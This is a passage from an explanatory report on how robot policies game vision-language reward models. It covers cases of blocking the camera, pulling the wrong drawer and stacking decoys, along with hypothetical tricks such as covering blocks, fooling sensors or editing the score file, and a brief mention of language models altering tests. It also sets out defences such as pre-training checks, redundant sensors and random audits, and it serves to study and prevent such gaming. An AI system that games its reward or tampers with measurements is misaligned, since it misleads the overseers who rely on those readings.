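The paper's remedy is to rewrite the model's instruction without changing the model. A second vision-language model receives the current instruction, a demonstration and some of the mistakes, and proposes new wording. A program keeps the new wording if it reduces errors on the clips, where avoiding false positives counts a hundred times as much as recognising successes. The final instruction for the nut describes a grey circular object that must sit fully on the peg with no visible gap. With this instruction, the model produced no false positives on the clips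 and recognised 14.9 percent of the finished attempts. On a can-placing task, false positives fell from 26.1 percent to zero, but recognised successes also fell, from 100 to 68.8 percent.

Policies generally learned better from these stricter rewards. Gumbsch and colleagues report that a physical arm learning to put a lid on a pot had a 20 percent higher success rate after about 100 attempts with the new instruction than with the original. But every clip used to choose the wording came from a successful demonstration, sometimes cut short. None showed an arm putting the wrong object on the peg or blocking the camera's view, so there was no way to tell from the clips whether the new instruction would reward those failures.

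### Scores that a person would reject

Models built for robotics make similar mistakes. *ROBOREWARD* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model that scored videos of a physical arm from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The model gave a 5 when the gripper missed a drawer's handle and the drawer stayed shut, but a 2 when the arm pulled the drawer open. It also gave a 5 when the arm was still holding a toy monkey above the towel it was supposed to put the toy on. That last error resembles the apparent grasp of 2017, except that a person could easily see the monkey was in the air.

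Lee and colleagues trained their own scorer, RoboReward-8B, on about 45,000 scored examples. Most robot recordings show successes, so they created examples of failure by changing the instruction paired with a video. For instance, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They then used three sources of reward to train the physical arm on two tasks, with 20 test trials each.

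| Source of the reward | Toy placed on towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The more accurate scorer produced the better policy. In simulation, too, a scorer's accuracy on recorded videos correlated strongly (0.83) with the success of the policies it trained. Lee and colleagues conclude that this accuracy is a good guide to how useful a scorer will be in training.

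A success rate doesn't show whether a failed policy was getting high scores, so Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, compared two quantities across 40 manipulation tasks. Perceived success is the scorer's highest progress score in each attempt, averaged over attempts, and true success is the same average for the real reward. The robots began with random movements and learned only from the scorer's output. If perceived success is high and true success is low, the policy has learned to exploit the scorer. If both are low, the scorer has correctly given the failed attempts low scores, but those scores haven't given the policy enough guidance to improve.

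When GPT-5 or Google's Gemini models were the scorer, failed policies mostly had high perceived success. With SOLE-R1, a model that Schroeder and colleagues trained for this purpose, failed policies usually had low perceived success. Robots reached at least 50 percent success on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1 and on 7 with GPT-5. The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and identified the main cause of each failure.

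| Main error by the scorer | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported success that the images contradicted | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Missed a brief event, such as a latch opening | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Couldn't settle an object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Relied on signs of success, such as a gripper near a handle | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

The general-purpose models sometimes classified a blocked view as a successful lift. Some policies learned to position the camera or the objects so that the model scored the attempt as a success. This is closer to a sorting robot covering a stray block than the nut or monkey examples are, because the robot changed what the picture showed.

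Training SOLE-R1 on examples of failure made it harder to exploit. When Schroeder and colleagues removed the genuinely unsuccessful attempts from its training data, robots exploited the scorer much more often, for example by hovering near the target or blocking the view of a failure. The researchers classified SOLE-R1's errors themselves, so the comparison in the table may favour it somewhat. They also warn that policies can still exploit its mistakes.

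### Two drawers and one score

In these cases, measuring true success reveals the problem. A drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, whose stacking result came up earlier, is more troubling because true success also rose.

A simulated arm is told to "open the middle drawer" of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the arm pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. In most other failures, the arm makes little progress.

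The arm runs a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and refines them in several steps into a short sequence of movements. After learning from demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 88 of 512 test attempts (17.2 percent), pulled the wrong drawer in 72 (14.1 percent) and failed in some other way in 352. Luo and colleagues then trained it further by reinforcement learning, with 40 rounds of 126 attempts and a score at the end of each attempt.

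Some of the training runs used Robometer, a reward model that Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) present in *ROBOMETER*. It takes eight frames from the attempt and returns the probability that the robot has completed the instruction. Other runs used RoboReward-8B, and a third set, the control, used the simulator's own record of how far the middle drawer had opened. The task and training method were the same throughout, so any harm that appeared only with the visual scores would have to come from those scores.

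| Reward during training | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The control's increase of 1.6 points is within the margin of error, so the control may have had no effect on wrong-object failures, but the increases under the visual scores are well outside that margin. Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in all five Robometer runs, while the changes in the five control runs ranged from −0.4 to +4.1 points.

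Under Robometer, the success rate rose from 17 to 27 percent, but the share of attempts that failed on the wrong drawer also rose, from 14 to 25 percent. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed the second change. Counting successful attempts that also pulled out the upper drawer, the share of attempts that disturbed that drawer rose by 15.7 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for the control.

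The extra wrong-object failures mostly replaced attempts that had already been failing. Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different starting policy and cabinet layout, and compared attempts from the same initial conditions before and after training. Across five Robometer runs, of the attempts that had made little progress before training, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures.

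The behavior carried over to a physical robot arm. The researchers placed the arm in front of a matching cabinet and ran the policies without further training, with 120 trials for each condition.

| Policy on the physical arm | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| After training on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| After training on the simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |

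The gap between 24.2 and 10.0 percent is uncertain, with a margin of error running from about 4 to 25 points. Still, each of the three Robometer policies pulled the wrong drawer more often than any of the three control policies. Because all the training took place in simulation, the trials show that the fault persists on hardware, but not how quickly a robot would learn it by practising on a real cabinet.

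### Why the scorer looked accurate

A common test of a scorer is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect scorer gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5.

On the starting policy's 512 attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of .850, which most people would consider good. But when Luo and colleagues compared successes with wrong-object failures alone, it was .539, hardly better than a coin toss. Against all the other failures it was .914. The overall figure is an average of these two, weighted by how many failures of each kind there are. Wrong-object failures made up 72 of the 424 failures, or 17 percent:

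0.17 × .539 + 0.83 × .914 = .850

The overall AUROC would still have been about .76 even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success. In the experiment with the other starting policy, pulling the wrong drawer usually scored higher than opening the right one. The AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures was only .372, yet the overall AUROC was .813.

To find out what the score depended on, Luo and colleagues rescored recorded attempts with different instructions. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", every kind of attempt averaged below .02. When it was "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged .747, while those that opened the top drawer and left the middle one shut averaged .602. The score therefore depended heavily on whether the robot was opening a drawer, but not on whether it was the right one. RoboReward-8B had the same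 weakness.

This is surprising, because the training data for both scorers included instructions that did not match the video. Liang and colleagues trained Robometer to report no progress when a video showed a different task. They also criticised RoboReward for often giving full marks to a robot that had picked up the wrong object. In their own test on a physical arm, training with Robometer raised success from 20 to 85 percent, compared with 55 percent for RoboReward. Liang and colleagues may well be right that Robometer is the better scorer overall, but it has the same fault they found in RoboReward. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training videos in which a robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

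Their result also limits the conclusion Lee and colleagues drew from the correlation of 0.83. Accuracy averaged over many recordings may predict how much success will rise, but it can be high despite errors on the one kind of failure that training will make more common.

### Which outcomes become more common?

To predict which outcomes will grow, Luo and colleagues use a standard result about training with a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a new policy has moved from the old one. If p is an outcome's share of attempts under the old policy and q its share under the new one, then:

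KL = sum of q × ln(q ÷ p) over all outcomes

This is zero when nothing has changed. Training with the penalty maximises:

average score − β × KL

where β sets the price of moving away from the old policy. Now suppose the new policy shifts a tiny share of its attempts from outcome A to outcome B. It gains the difference between their scores and pays β times the difference between their values of ln(q ÷ p). At the best mix, no such shift can help, so gain and cost must be equal for every pair of outcomes. That is possible only if:

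new share = old share × e^(score ÷ β) ÷ total

where the total makes the new shares add up to 100 percent. Each outcome's share is multiplied by a number that rises with its score, and an outcome becomes more common if its multiplier is above average. When β is large, so that the policy changes only a little, e^(score ÷ β) is close to 1 + score ÷ β. An outcome then grows exactly when its mean score is higher than the average score of all the attempts it competes with.

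The table applies this to the drawer with β = 1/2, which makes the multiplier e^(2 × score). The score for other failures is calculated from the overall average of .32.

| Outcome | Share before | Mean score | Multiplier | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | .64 | 3.60 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | .61 | 3.39 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | .18 | 1.43 | 47% |

Successes score higher than wrong-object failures here, as they should, but both score far above .32. Both therefore become more common, while attempts that made no progress become less common. After real training on Robometer, about 27 percent of attempts were successes and 25 percent were wrong-object failures.

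This calculation treats all attempts with the same outcome as having the same score. When Luo and colleagues weighted the 512 recorded attempts individually, they predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Across eight training runs, the actual increases were 10.0 and 10.2. The prediction for wrong-object failures was too low, perhaps because reweighting can only change how often the policy repeats existing behaviour, while training can also produce new behaviour. Their training method also limited the size of each update instead of penalising the total distance from the old policy, so the formula fits it only roughly.

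The rule suggests that some of these problems might fade with more training. If 85 percent of attempts succeeded, 10 percent ended at the wrong drawer and 5 percent failed in other ways, the average score would be about .614. That is slightly higher than the .61 for a wrong-object failure, so these failures would start to become less common, assuming the scores stayed the same. But under the other starting policy, wrong-object failures averaged .70 and successes .63, so the failures would keep becoming more common and eventually displace the successes.

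Luo and colleagues observed such a takeover with a simpler learner, which could only choose among 24 fixed sets of starting numbers for the diffusion policy. In one run trained on Robometer's score, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. When the same kind of learner trained on the simulator's record, it succeeded 54 times. According to theory, a harmful switch exists for almost any imperfect reward, and this rule helps predict which of these switches training will make.

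### The red cube and its decoys

Luo and colleagues tested the rule on a task closer to sorting. A simulated arm had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube, either blue or a slightly different red, lay beside the red cube. The policy had learned from demonstrations in which the arm stacked the red cube half the time and the decoy the other half, and it had come to choose mostly by position. When it took the cube in one position more often, it took the other cube less often. Wrong stacks therefore mainly replaced correct ones, so the rule compares the scores of those two outcomes.

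Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whichever of the two reddish cubes it was. Before training, the researchers used such scores to make a prediction for each of three placements.

| Placement | Mean score, wrong stack | Mean score, correct stack | Wrong stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube first, near-red decoy second | .67 | .55 | 20% → 69% |
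| Near-red decoy first, red cube second | .52 | .73 | 18% → 0% |
| Red cube first, near-red or blue decoy second | .45 | .67 | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the placement where training on Robometer sharply increased wrong stacks, training on the simulator's record of correct stacks eliminated them. In the other two placements, training on Robometer raised success to 88 and 84 percent. Swapping the two reddish cubes was enough to make the robot learn the right task from Robometer instead of the wrong one.

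The policy's habits also mattered in the last placement. Robometer scored stacks of the blue decoy at only about .17 but still scored stacks of the near-red decoy at .67. The policy chose positions in much the same way whichever decoy was present, so it learned from the low blue scores to take the cube in the first position, which also eliminated the near-red mistakes.

With some scorers, training can teach a robot to stack a decoy even when its colour is obviously wrong. LIV, an older model that measures how well the final image matches the instruction, had the opposite weakness. Training the simpler learner on LIV made stacks of the blue decoy significantly more common in all four runs, but didn't do so for the near-red one. In one run, correct stacks fell from 20 to 6 out of 64 and blue stacks rose from 21 to 46.

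### A check before training, and a repair

Developers can apply the rule before training because it needs only the starting policy's attempts. Luo and colleagues propose running the starting policy once, labelling every attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scoring them all with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they are compared with, training will probably make them more common.

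The check took between 120 and 512 attempts in their studies, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. It was right in all nine cases where they tried it, and they made seven of those predictions before training. It also gave a warning on videos from the physical arm, where the starting policy's wrong-object failures averaged .59, compared with .10 for all its attempts. However, the nine cases cover only two tasks, so they are weaker evidence than nine separate tasks would be. The check also can't assess a trick that the starting policy never tries, or one that the person labelling the attempts doesn't recognise.

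If the check gives a warning, gentler training only slows the problem. Another proposed fix was to score each attempt under both the correct instruction and one naming the wrong drawer, then subtract the second score from the first. This made the problem worse because it ranked most wrong-object failures above successes.

The repair that worked was to change the images before Robometer scored them. After each attempt, a program restores the simulator to its state at each of the eight frames. It leaves the robot and the object named in the instruction as they were in that frame, moves every other object back to where it started, and draws the scene again. If the arm pulled only the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its original position and the middle one still closed, so the attempt gets a low score.

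On the drawer task, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from .61 to .19, while the average score of successes fell only from .64 to .61. The overall average was now .27, so the check no longer gave a warning. After training on the new scores, the success rate rose by 14.1 points and the wrong-object failure rate by 1.9, almost the same as after training on the simulator's own record. In the stacking placement that had gone wrong, the wrong stacks disappeared and the success rate rose from 19 to 82 percent. On the physical arm, policies trained this way pulled the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials.

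Two further experiments help explain why the repair worked. When the program redrew the images without putting anything back, the policies still stacked the wrong cube in 47 to 91 of 128 attempts, so redrawing alone made no difference. The other experiment used a simpler rule that cancelled the reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. After training with this rule, successes on the drawer task fell from 88 to 25 out of 512, because the starting policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes.

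The repair works without labeled failures but requires a simulator that can move objects back and redraw the scene. The physical arm benefited only because its policies had been trained in simulation.

### Misread pictures and misleading ones

When the arm pulled the upper drawer, the camera images accurately showed what had happened. In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, the fault was in the reward function R, not the observation O. A person looking at the same eight frames could have seen that the wrong drawer was open. But a person looking down at a sorting bin couldn't see a blue block under a red one, and would probably judge the sort correct.

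Showing a person the images that the scorer received should therefore help tell the two problems apart. If the person gives the right answer, the scorer misjudged the evidence, and a better scorer could in principle fix this. If the person also gets it wrong, the robot has kept the evidence out of the images, and no scorer limited to those images can reliably recover it. The shut drawer that received full marks and the nut both look like misjudgments. The policies that learned to block the view combined both problems, since the robot removed the evidence and the scorer then counted the attempt as a success without it.

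Pulling the wrong drawer is still specification gaming, and the policy raises its score by changing something the camera measures, the position of the upper drawer. It isn't measurement tampering, because only one reading was involved. There is also no sign of planning. The policy sometimes pulled the wrong drawer before this training, and the reward reinforced that behavior.

### How close is stacking by colour to sorting?

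Stacking the red cube, like sorting, requires the robot to pick an object by its colour and put it in the right place. A wrong stack corresponds to a blue block in the red bin, and the preference for one position resembles a sorting robot's habit of always taking the nearest block.

But the stacking arm handled one cube, and the scorer rated one result. A sorting robot might place twenty blocks before it gets a score, and one mistake among nineteen correct placements would change the final picture much less than a wrong cube standing alone on a block. The experiments don't show how Robometer would score the twenty-block picture. The arm also had no incentive to cover one cube with another.

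The repair would also be harder to use. The instruction "sort the blocks by colour" refers to every block on the table, so there would be no unnamed objects to put back. Developers would have to divide the job into single moves, such as "put the red block on the left into the red bin", and score each one separately.

The rule about competing outcomes carries over more easily to the imaginary sorting cell. Suppose an untrained arm drops red blocks, and 70 percent miss the bins and score 0, 20 percent land on the bare floor of the red bin and score 100, and 10 percent cover a stray blue block and score 200. Correct placements and covered strays both score above the average of 40, so both become more common at first, as successes and wrong-object failures did in the drawer experiment. Once the average passes 100, correct placements start to decline, while covering continues to grow as long as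 there are strays to cover.

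## How can a sorting task be measured so that it is harder to game?

In the imaginary sorting cell, the arm scores more for dropping a red block on a stray blue one than for placing it on the bare bin floor. Engineers can reduce this incentive by changing the scoring rule, adding instruments or taking the reading somewhere else. Each remedy stops only some tricks, depending on whether the arm alters the blocks, the camera's view or the stored score.

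### Adding conditions for success

Krakovna and colleagues propose extra conditions for the Lego task. One requires the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, which rules out flipping the block. Another requires the red block to line up with the blue block, which rules out lifting it somewhere else. An arm could still meet all these conditions by holding the red block in place without ever releasing it. To prevent this, the designer could also require the gripper to be open and the stack to stay up for a second or two.

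*Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a check of this kind on a physical arm. The check counts a grasp as successful only if the gripper is closed and a camera on the arm's wrist detects the object five times in a row. If each detection had a 5 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, five errors in a row would occur about once in 3.2 million tries. But a misleading view that lasts a second affects all five images, and the policy can change the camera's view by moving the wrist.

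In the sorting cell, the engineers could count a sort as successful only if the image shows 1,000 red pixels and no blue in the red bin, and 1,000 blue pixels and no red in the blue bin. The arm would then fail if it hid a blue block under a red one, because the blue bin would show only 900 blue pixels. The arm could still pass by swapping a red and a blue block and painting each to match its bin, holding a photograph of a perfect sort in front of the lens, or editing the score file.

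The stricter rule also rejects some correct sorts. If one blue block lands on another in the blue bin, every block is in the right place but the bin shows only 900 blue pixels. The engineers could lower the requirement to 900, but then a sort with a covered stray block would pass too. Both cases give 1,000 red pixels in one bin and 900 blue pixels in the other, so no threshold on these counts can separate them, and the cell needs another instrument.

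### Checking what went in against what came out

Suppose there are ten red blocks weighing 50 g each and ten blue blocks weighing 60 g each, with a scale under each bin. A correct sort puts 500 g in the red bin and 600 g in the blue one, however the blocks overlap. If a blue block is hidden in the red bin, the scales read 560 g and 540 g.

Weight alone can still mislead. Four red blocks and five blue ones also weigh 500 g, and the remaining six red and five blue weigh 600 g. Both scales would show a perfect sort although more than half of the red bin's contents were blue. Counting the blocks as they fall into each bin solves this. If r and b are the numbers of red and blue blocks in the red bin, a correct sort requires:

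r + b = 10 and 50r + 60b = 500

The only combination that passes the weight check is ten red blocks and no blue ones. The check catches misplaced blocks that have been covered or painted, since paint adds little weight, and blocks that the arm has pushed off the table. It doesn't stop the arm from leaning on a scale or changing the stored numbers. The engineers should also record each block's class before the arm can touch it, so that they know what arrived.

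A balance check has to follow each class separately. The Oregon Department of Environmental Quality's *2023 Oregon Outbound Commingled Recycling Composition Study* (2026) compares estimates of the mixed recycling that entered sorting plants with estimates of what left them. The totals were 291,922 tons in and 289,707 tons out, a difference of less than 1 percent. Yet 52 percent of the aluminium drink cans had ended up in the wrong place, mostly in bales of mixed paper. These cans still counted towards the total leaving the plants, so the sorting mistake did not change that total.

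Even a small imbalance can be large compared with a rare class. The 2,215 missing tons exceeded the weight of all the aluminium drink cans, which the two estimates put at 1,277 and 1,500 tons. Oregon DEQ attributes such differences partly to moisture, changes in stock and different crews sorting the samples. Inputs and outputs can be matched much more closely in a sorting cell with twenty known blocks than in a waste plant.

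### Where and when to take the reading

The ZenRobotics prototype threw objects onto a separate belt and photographed them there. Kujala and colleagues point out that nothing else, including the gripper, is in the picture to confuse it. If the arm also can't reach the camera or the belt, it can't cover the lens or rearrange the objects after letting go.

The robot can still do anything before the throw, such as painting an object or gripping a blue one underneath a red one. Kujala and colleagues suggest photographing the objects in flight, which would help if the objects separate in the air. One could still hide behind the other, so a second camera at right angles to the first would make the trick harder. They also suggest having the robot handle the thrown objects further to make sure they all belong to the right class. A different machine should probably do this, because a robot that loses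 points for every blue object it uncovers can score higher by checking less carefully.

Measuring later also has drawbacks. The arm can't correct a mistake once a block is out of reach, and the delay can make it harder to determine during training which movement caused a low score.

### Two sensors and one trick

Suppose a sensor passes 5 percent of bad sorts. If a second sensor has the same error rate and its errors are independent of the first's, both will pass 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of bad sorts. Among 1,000 bad sorts, each sensor would pass about 50, but only two or three would get past both.

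Real sensors often share causes of error, such as poor lighting. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both are wrong is:

0.05² + ρ × 0.05 × 0.95

A correlation of just 0.2 between the sensors' errors raises the chance that both pass a bad sort from 0.25 to 1.2 percent. Even this formula describes only the bad sorts that occurred during testing. If the arm finds one movement that fools both sensors, it can repeat it, and every sort made that way gets a false pass. The 0.25 percent then does not predict how often the sensors will be wrong, because the arm's behavior determines how often that movement occurs.

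Designers should therefore choose sensors that fail for different reasons. The table shows how some tricks would affect three pairs of sensors in the sorting cell. The camera underneath the cell looks up through a glass floor.

| What the arm does | Two cameras above | One camera above, one below | Camera above, scale below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts a red block on a stray blue one | Fools both | Fools one | Fools one |
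| Paints a stray blue block red all over | Fools both | Fools both | Fools one |
| Holds a card over one lens | Fools one | Fools one | Fools one |
| Rewrites the final score | Fools both | Fools both | Fools both |

Using two cameras above the bins helps when one lens is dirty but does little when a block is covered. A scale adds more than a second camera because it doesn't depend on colour. No pair of sensors protects the final score, because both readings pass through the same computer. The engineers would have to keep that computer out of the arm's reach and also store each sensor's readings somewhere else.

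Adding a camera may improve a measurement only slightly, even when no policy is trying to fool it. *AnyviewMeter* (2026) tests reward models on recordings of a physical arm from a fixed camera and a wrist camera. One of the three tasks is to place a cup on a plate of the same colour. A model trained on both views ranked moments by progress, scoring 0.844 to 0.849 out of a perfect 1 with either camera alone. Averaging the two views raised the score only to 0.869, possibly because the same model interpreted both views and made similar mistakes. No policy trained against these scores, so the test can't show how hard they would be to exploit.

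The arm's movements can also serve as evidence. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) sets up two detectors for simulated attempts that a program has wrongly recorded as successes. One uses only the speeds of the arm's joints, and the other uses the object's position and visible area in the final picture. In the sorting cell, joint records could show that the arm never travelled from the red bin to the blue one, so it can't have carried a stray across. The arm could still make the trip with an empty gripper, but that would take about as long as doing the job.

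How the engineers combine the sensors matters too. In the next table, each sensor passes 5 percent of bad sorts and rejects 5 percent of good ones, and all errors are independent.

| Rule for success | Bad sorts passed by chance | Good sorts rejected by chance | Sensors the arm must fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor passes | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| Both of two pass | 0.25% | 9.75% | 2 |
| At least two of three pass | 0.73% | 0.73% | 2 |
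| All of three pass | 0.01% | 14.3% | 3 |

A majority vote among three sensors handles random errors best, because it rarely passes a bad sort or rejects a good one. But the third sensor adds no protection against an arm that exploits sensor weaknesses, and it may even help the arm, which then has to fool only the two easiest sensors.

### How recycling plants audit their sorting

Recycling plants have a version of the hidden-block problem, since nobody can see into the middle of a bale. They check some of the sorted material by taking it apart by hand.

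*Sample, measure and record the waste your materials facility processes* (2025), official guidance for England and Wales, requires a plant to take at least one sample from every 75 tonnes that a supplier delivers. These samples must average at least 60 kg, and sorted material has separate minimums.

| Sorted material | One sample per | Minimum sample | Share examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic | 15 tonnes | 20 kg | 0.13% |
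| Metal | 20 tonnes | 10 kg | 0.05% |
| Glass | 50 tonnes | 10 kg | 0.02% |
| Paper and card | 60 tonnes | 50 kg | 0.08% |

*Developing a suitable sampling methodology* (2024) describes an audit in which staff can choose a bale at random after production and before it enters stock. They weigh the sample, sort it by hand into categories and weigh each category. To check the audit, they compare the combined weight of the categories with the sample's original weight, and the two should be within 5 percent.

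Samples this small can give a fair estimate of purity only if they are representative, so the guidance forbids plants from sampling only the cleanest material. In its example, a plant gets 20 percent of its waste from a dirty collection round, 60 percent from an average one and 20 percent from a clean one. If it takes 100 samples, it could take them from the three rounds in the same proportions. Taking all 100 from the clean round would make the incoming waste look better than it is.

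The plants do this sampling themselves, but they must keep the records for seven years and show them to the regulator on request, according to *Report your materials facility data to your regulator* (2025). Oregon gives plants less control. *Commingled Recycling Processing Facilities and Limited Sort Facilities*, part of the Oregon Administrative Rules, requires each plant that sorts mixed recycling to have at least one unannounced assessment by hand in the first two and a half years, and normally two in each five-year period after that. If the assessors examine bales, the regulator or its contractor chooses which ones. No more than 5 percent of the weight may be contamination.

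The 2023 study that preceded these standards announced its visits because the crew needed space to work and the plants had volunteered. The crew visited eight plants twice, six months apart, and sorted 375 samples into 47 categories. Oregon DEQ acknowledges that surprise visits would have been better for sample integrity, but argues that the plants had no reason to clean up their material, since good results might have led to stricter standards. By the same logic, a plant might have had a reason to make its material look worse than usual, though the study contains no sign that any did.

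The crew found 12.7 percent contamination in mixed paper and 6.3 percent in aluminium. The aluminium figure was not far above the 5 percent limit, but the plants recovered only 48 percent of the drink cans. An audit that opened only aluminium bales would have missed most of the problem, because the lost cans were in other bales and in the rubbish.

Both sets of rules allow AI to analyse samples only if there is evidence that it does about as well as people. Oregon still requires a hand sort at least once every five years for comparison. This is sensible, because a comparison on ordinary waste might not reveal an error that a sorting robot could later learn to cause.

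A random hand inspection of a robot's sorting can expose a covered block, a blocked lens or an altered score, because the inspector doesn't rely on the robot's readings. It can expose painted blocks only if the inspector tests the plastic instead of looking at the colour. Inspections also have to be unpredictable, or a capable robot could learn to sort properly only when it expects one.

Fines discourage gaming only if inspectors catch a large enough share of covered blocks, but finding out whether a robot games its score at all takes fewer inspections. If it hides a stray in 5 percent of bins, opening 20 random bins gives a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. If it does so in 1 percent of bins, an inspector needs to open about 300 for a 95 percent chance, so even a long run of inspections can miss rare gaming.

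### A measure that never becomes the reward

Engineers can also record a measure of success without using it in training. Schroeder and colleagues recorded the true reward this way in their simulated tasks, which showed them that some policies had high scores but little success.

In the sorting cell, the engineers could train the arm on the camera's score and log the scale readings separately. If the camera's score rose from 1,700 to 1,950 but the share of bins with the right weight stayed at 60 percent, something would be wrong. Logging doesn't prevent gaming, but the engineers can use the readings to decide when to stop training and look in the bins.

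If the withheld measure is better, training on it is often the right choice in a simulator. Luo and colleagues found that training on the true outcome raised success without a clear rise in wrong-drawer failures. On a physical robot, the best measure may be a hand count that nobody can repeat after every attempt. And once the scales become part of the reward, training can reinforce movements that produce false readings, so the engineers need another independent check.

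A measure withheld from training can accidentally become a target if the engineers use it to choose a policy. If they train 100 policies and keep the one with the best weight record, they may select one that happens to rest its gripper on the scale, even though training never rewarded this. Reserving another measure for the final choice would help, as would opening the bins to check their contents.

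### Does each patch invite the next exploit?

One objection to all these measures is that an agent blocked from one trick will look for another. This happened in a simulated game of hide-and-seek described by Dharna and colleagues. The playing area originally had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it for ever. The researchers put walls around the area and penalised leaving it. The hiders later learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that sent the ramps through the new walls, where the seekers couldn't use them. The seekers learned to ride on top of boxes to get over the hiders' shelters.

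Dharna and colleagues also present two exploits in StarCraft II as a sequence. Agents first let enemy shields recover to earn points for damaging them again. After a patch, the agents ran out of the area where the training program controlled them. But one of the researchers recalls agents running away in the first experiments, which had no extra rewards for damage, so the second exploit may not have been a response to the patch.

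Some fixes to a gamed measure work. An agent playing Pokémon Red was rewarded for reaching screens unlike those it had already seen, and it stayed in the first town, where moving water and flowers kept changing the screen. Its designer raised the amount by which a screen had to differ to count as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

A more worrying version of the objection is that reviews mostly remove obvious exploits and leave subtle ones. Suppose a sorting task has eight obvious exploits and two subtle ones. If a review finds and fixes 90 percent of the obvious exploits and 5 percent of the subtle ones, an average of 0.8 obvious and 1.9 subtle exploits remain. The subtle share has risen from 20 to 70 percent, so a robot that still games its score will probably do so in a way that is hard to notice, and a clean review becomes less reassuring. But the total has fallen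 from 10 to 2.7, and the review created none of the subtle exploits. Patching makes matters worse mainly if people take the absence of obvious exploits as proof that no exploits remain. Dharna and colleagues recommend continuing to distrust a new objective even after extensive testing.

The best reply to the objection is that a measure only has to make gaming harder than doing the task for the particular agent being trained. In the earlier example, the untrained arm carried a stray once in 10,000 attempts and covered a stray once in 100, as if carrying took four steps and covering took two, each with a one-in-ten chance of success. Suppose the score now also requires the right weight, and faking the weight takes four more such steps. Covering a stray and faking the weight will together succeed once in a million attempts, so the arm will carry about 100 strays for every one it fakes. Training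 will then probably strengthen carrying first.

Using two readings makes the task harder to game only if the score requires both to be right. If the score adds them together, gaming either one earns reward, so a system can learn to game them one at a time during training.

The margin also shrinks as the agent improves. If the arm gets each step right half the time, it succeeds at carrying once in 16 attempts and at the six-step trick once in 64, so the gap falls from 100-fold to fourfold. Krakovna and colleagues likewise argue that a correct specification matters more as learning algorithms get better. An agent that can plan may find the trick without relying on chance.

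The reply is therefore strong for an arm that is bolted to a table, has a simple gripper and cannot access the scoring computer. It is much weaker for a general-purpose robot that can use tools. Engineers should repeat their tests whenever they give a robot a better policy or a new gripper. Tests that evolve, like those Hillis used for sorting networks, could automate some of this work.

### What strict checks cost

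Each extra condition can make the checker reject a correct sort. If an arm sorts correctly in 2 percent of its early attempts, a perfect checker rewards it about once in 50 attempts. A checker that recognises 90 percent of correct sorts rewards it only slightly less often, about once in 56. But with the rewritten instruction for the nut and peg, only 14.9 percent of finished attempts were recognised. At that rate, the arm would receive a reward about once in 336 attempts.

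The policies in that project still generally learned better from the stricter rewards, so slow learning can be worth accepting to avoid learning the wrong thing. The scorer that Schroeder and colleagues trained involved a similar trade-off. When robots failed to learn from it, it was usually because its scores were too flat or noisy to guide them. Showing the scorer more examples of partial progress may help more than relaxing its standard for success.

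A strict check can also encourage gaming if it leaves one exploit open. Wu and Tang's language models began altering the tests sooner when rewards for legitimate solutions were scarce. A robotic arm would face a similar incentive if its sorting cell rejected most correct sorts but still accepted a painted block. Before tightening a check, engineers should therefore measure how many good sorts it rejects as well as how many bad ones it stops.

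## Can a training method remove the reason to tamper with the reading?

Better checks make a false reading harder to produce, but a robot trained on the reading is still rewarded when it produces one. Some methods change what the training rewards, rather than the sensors, so that tampering brings no benefit. The papers proposing them report theory, simulations and tests on language models, but no trials on a physical robot.

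### Tomatoes that only look watered

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a simple version of the problem. An agent moves one square per step around a small grid and waters tomato plants by walking onto their squares. At every step, each tomato has a 3 percent chance of drying out, and the reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. One other square works like a bucket over the agent's head. While the agent stands there, it sees every tomato as watered, although the plants haven't changed. A second score, hidden from the agent, counts the tomatoes that really are watered.

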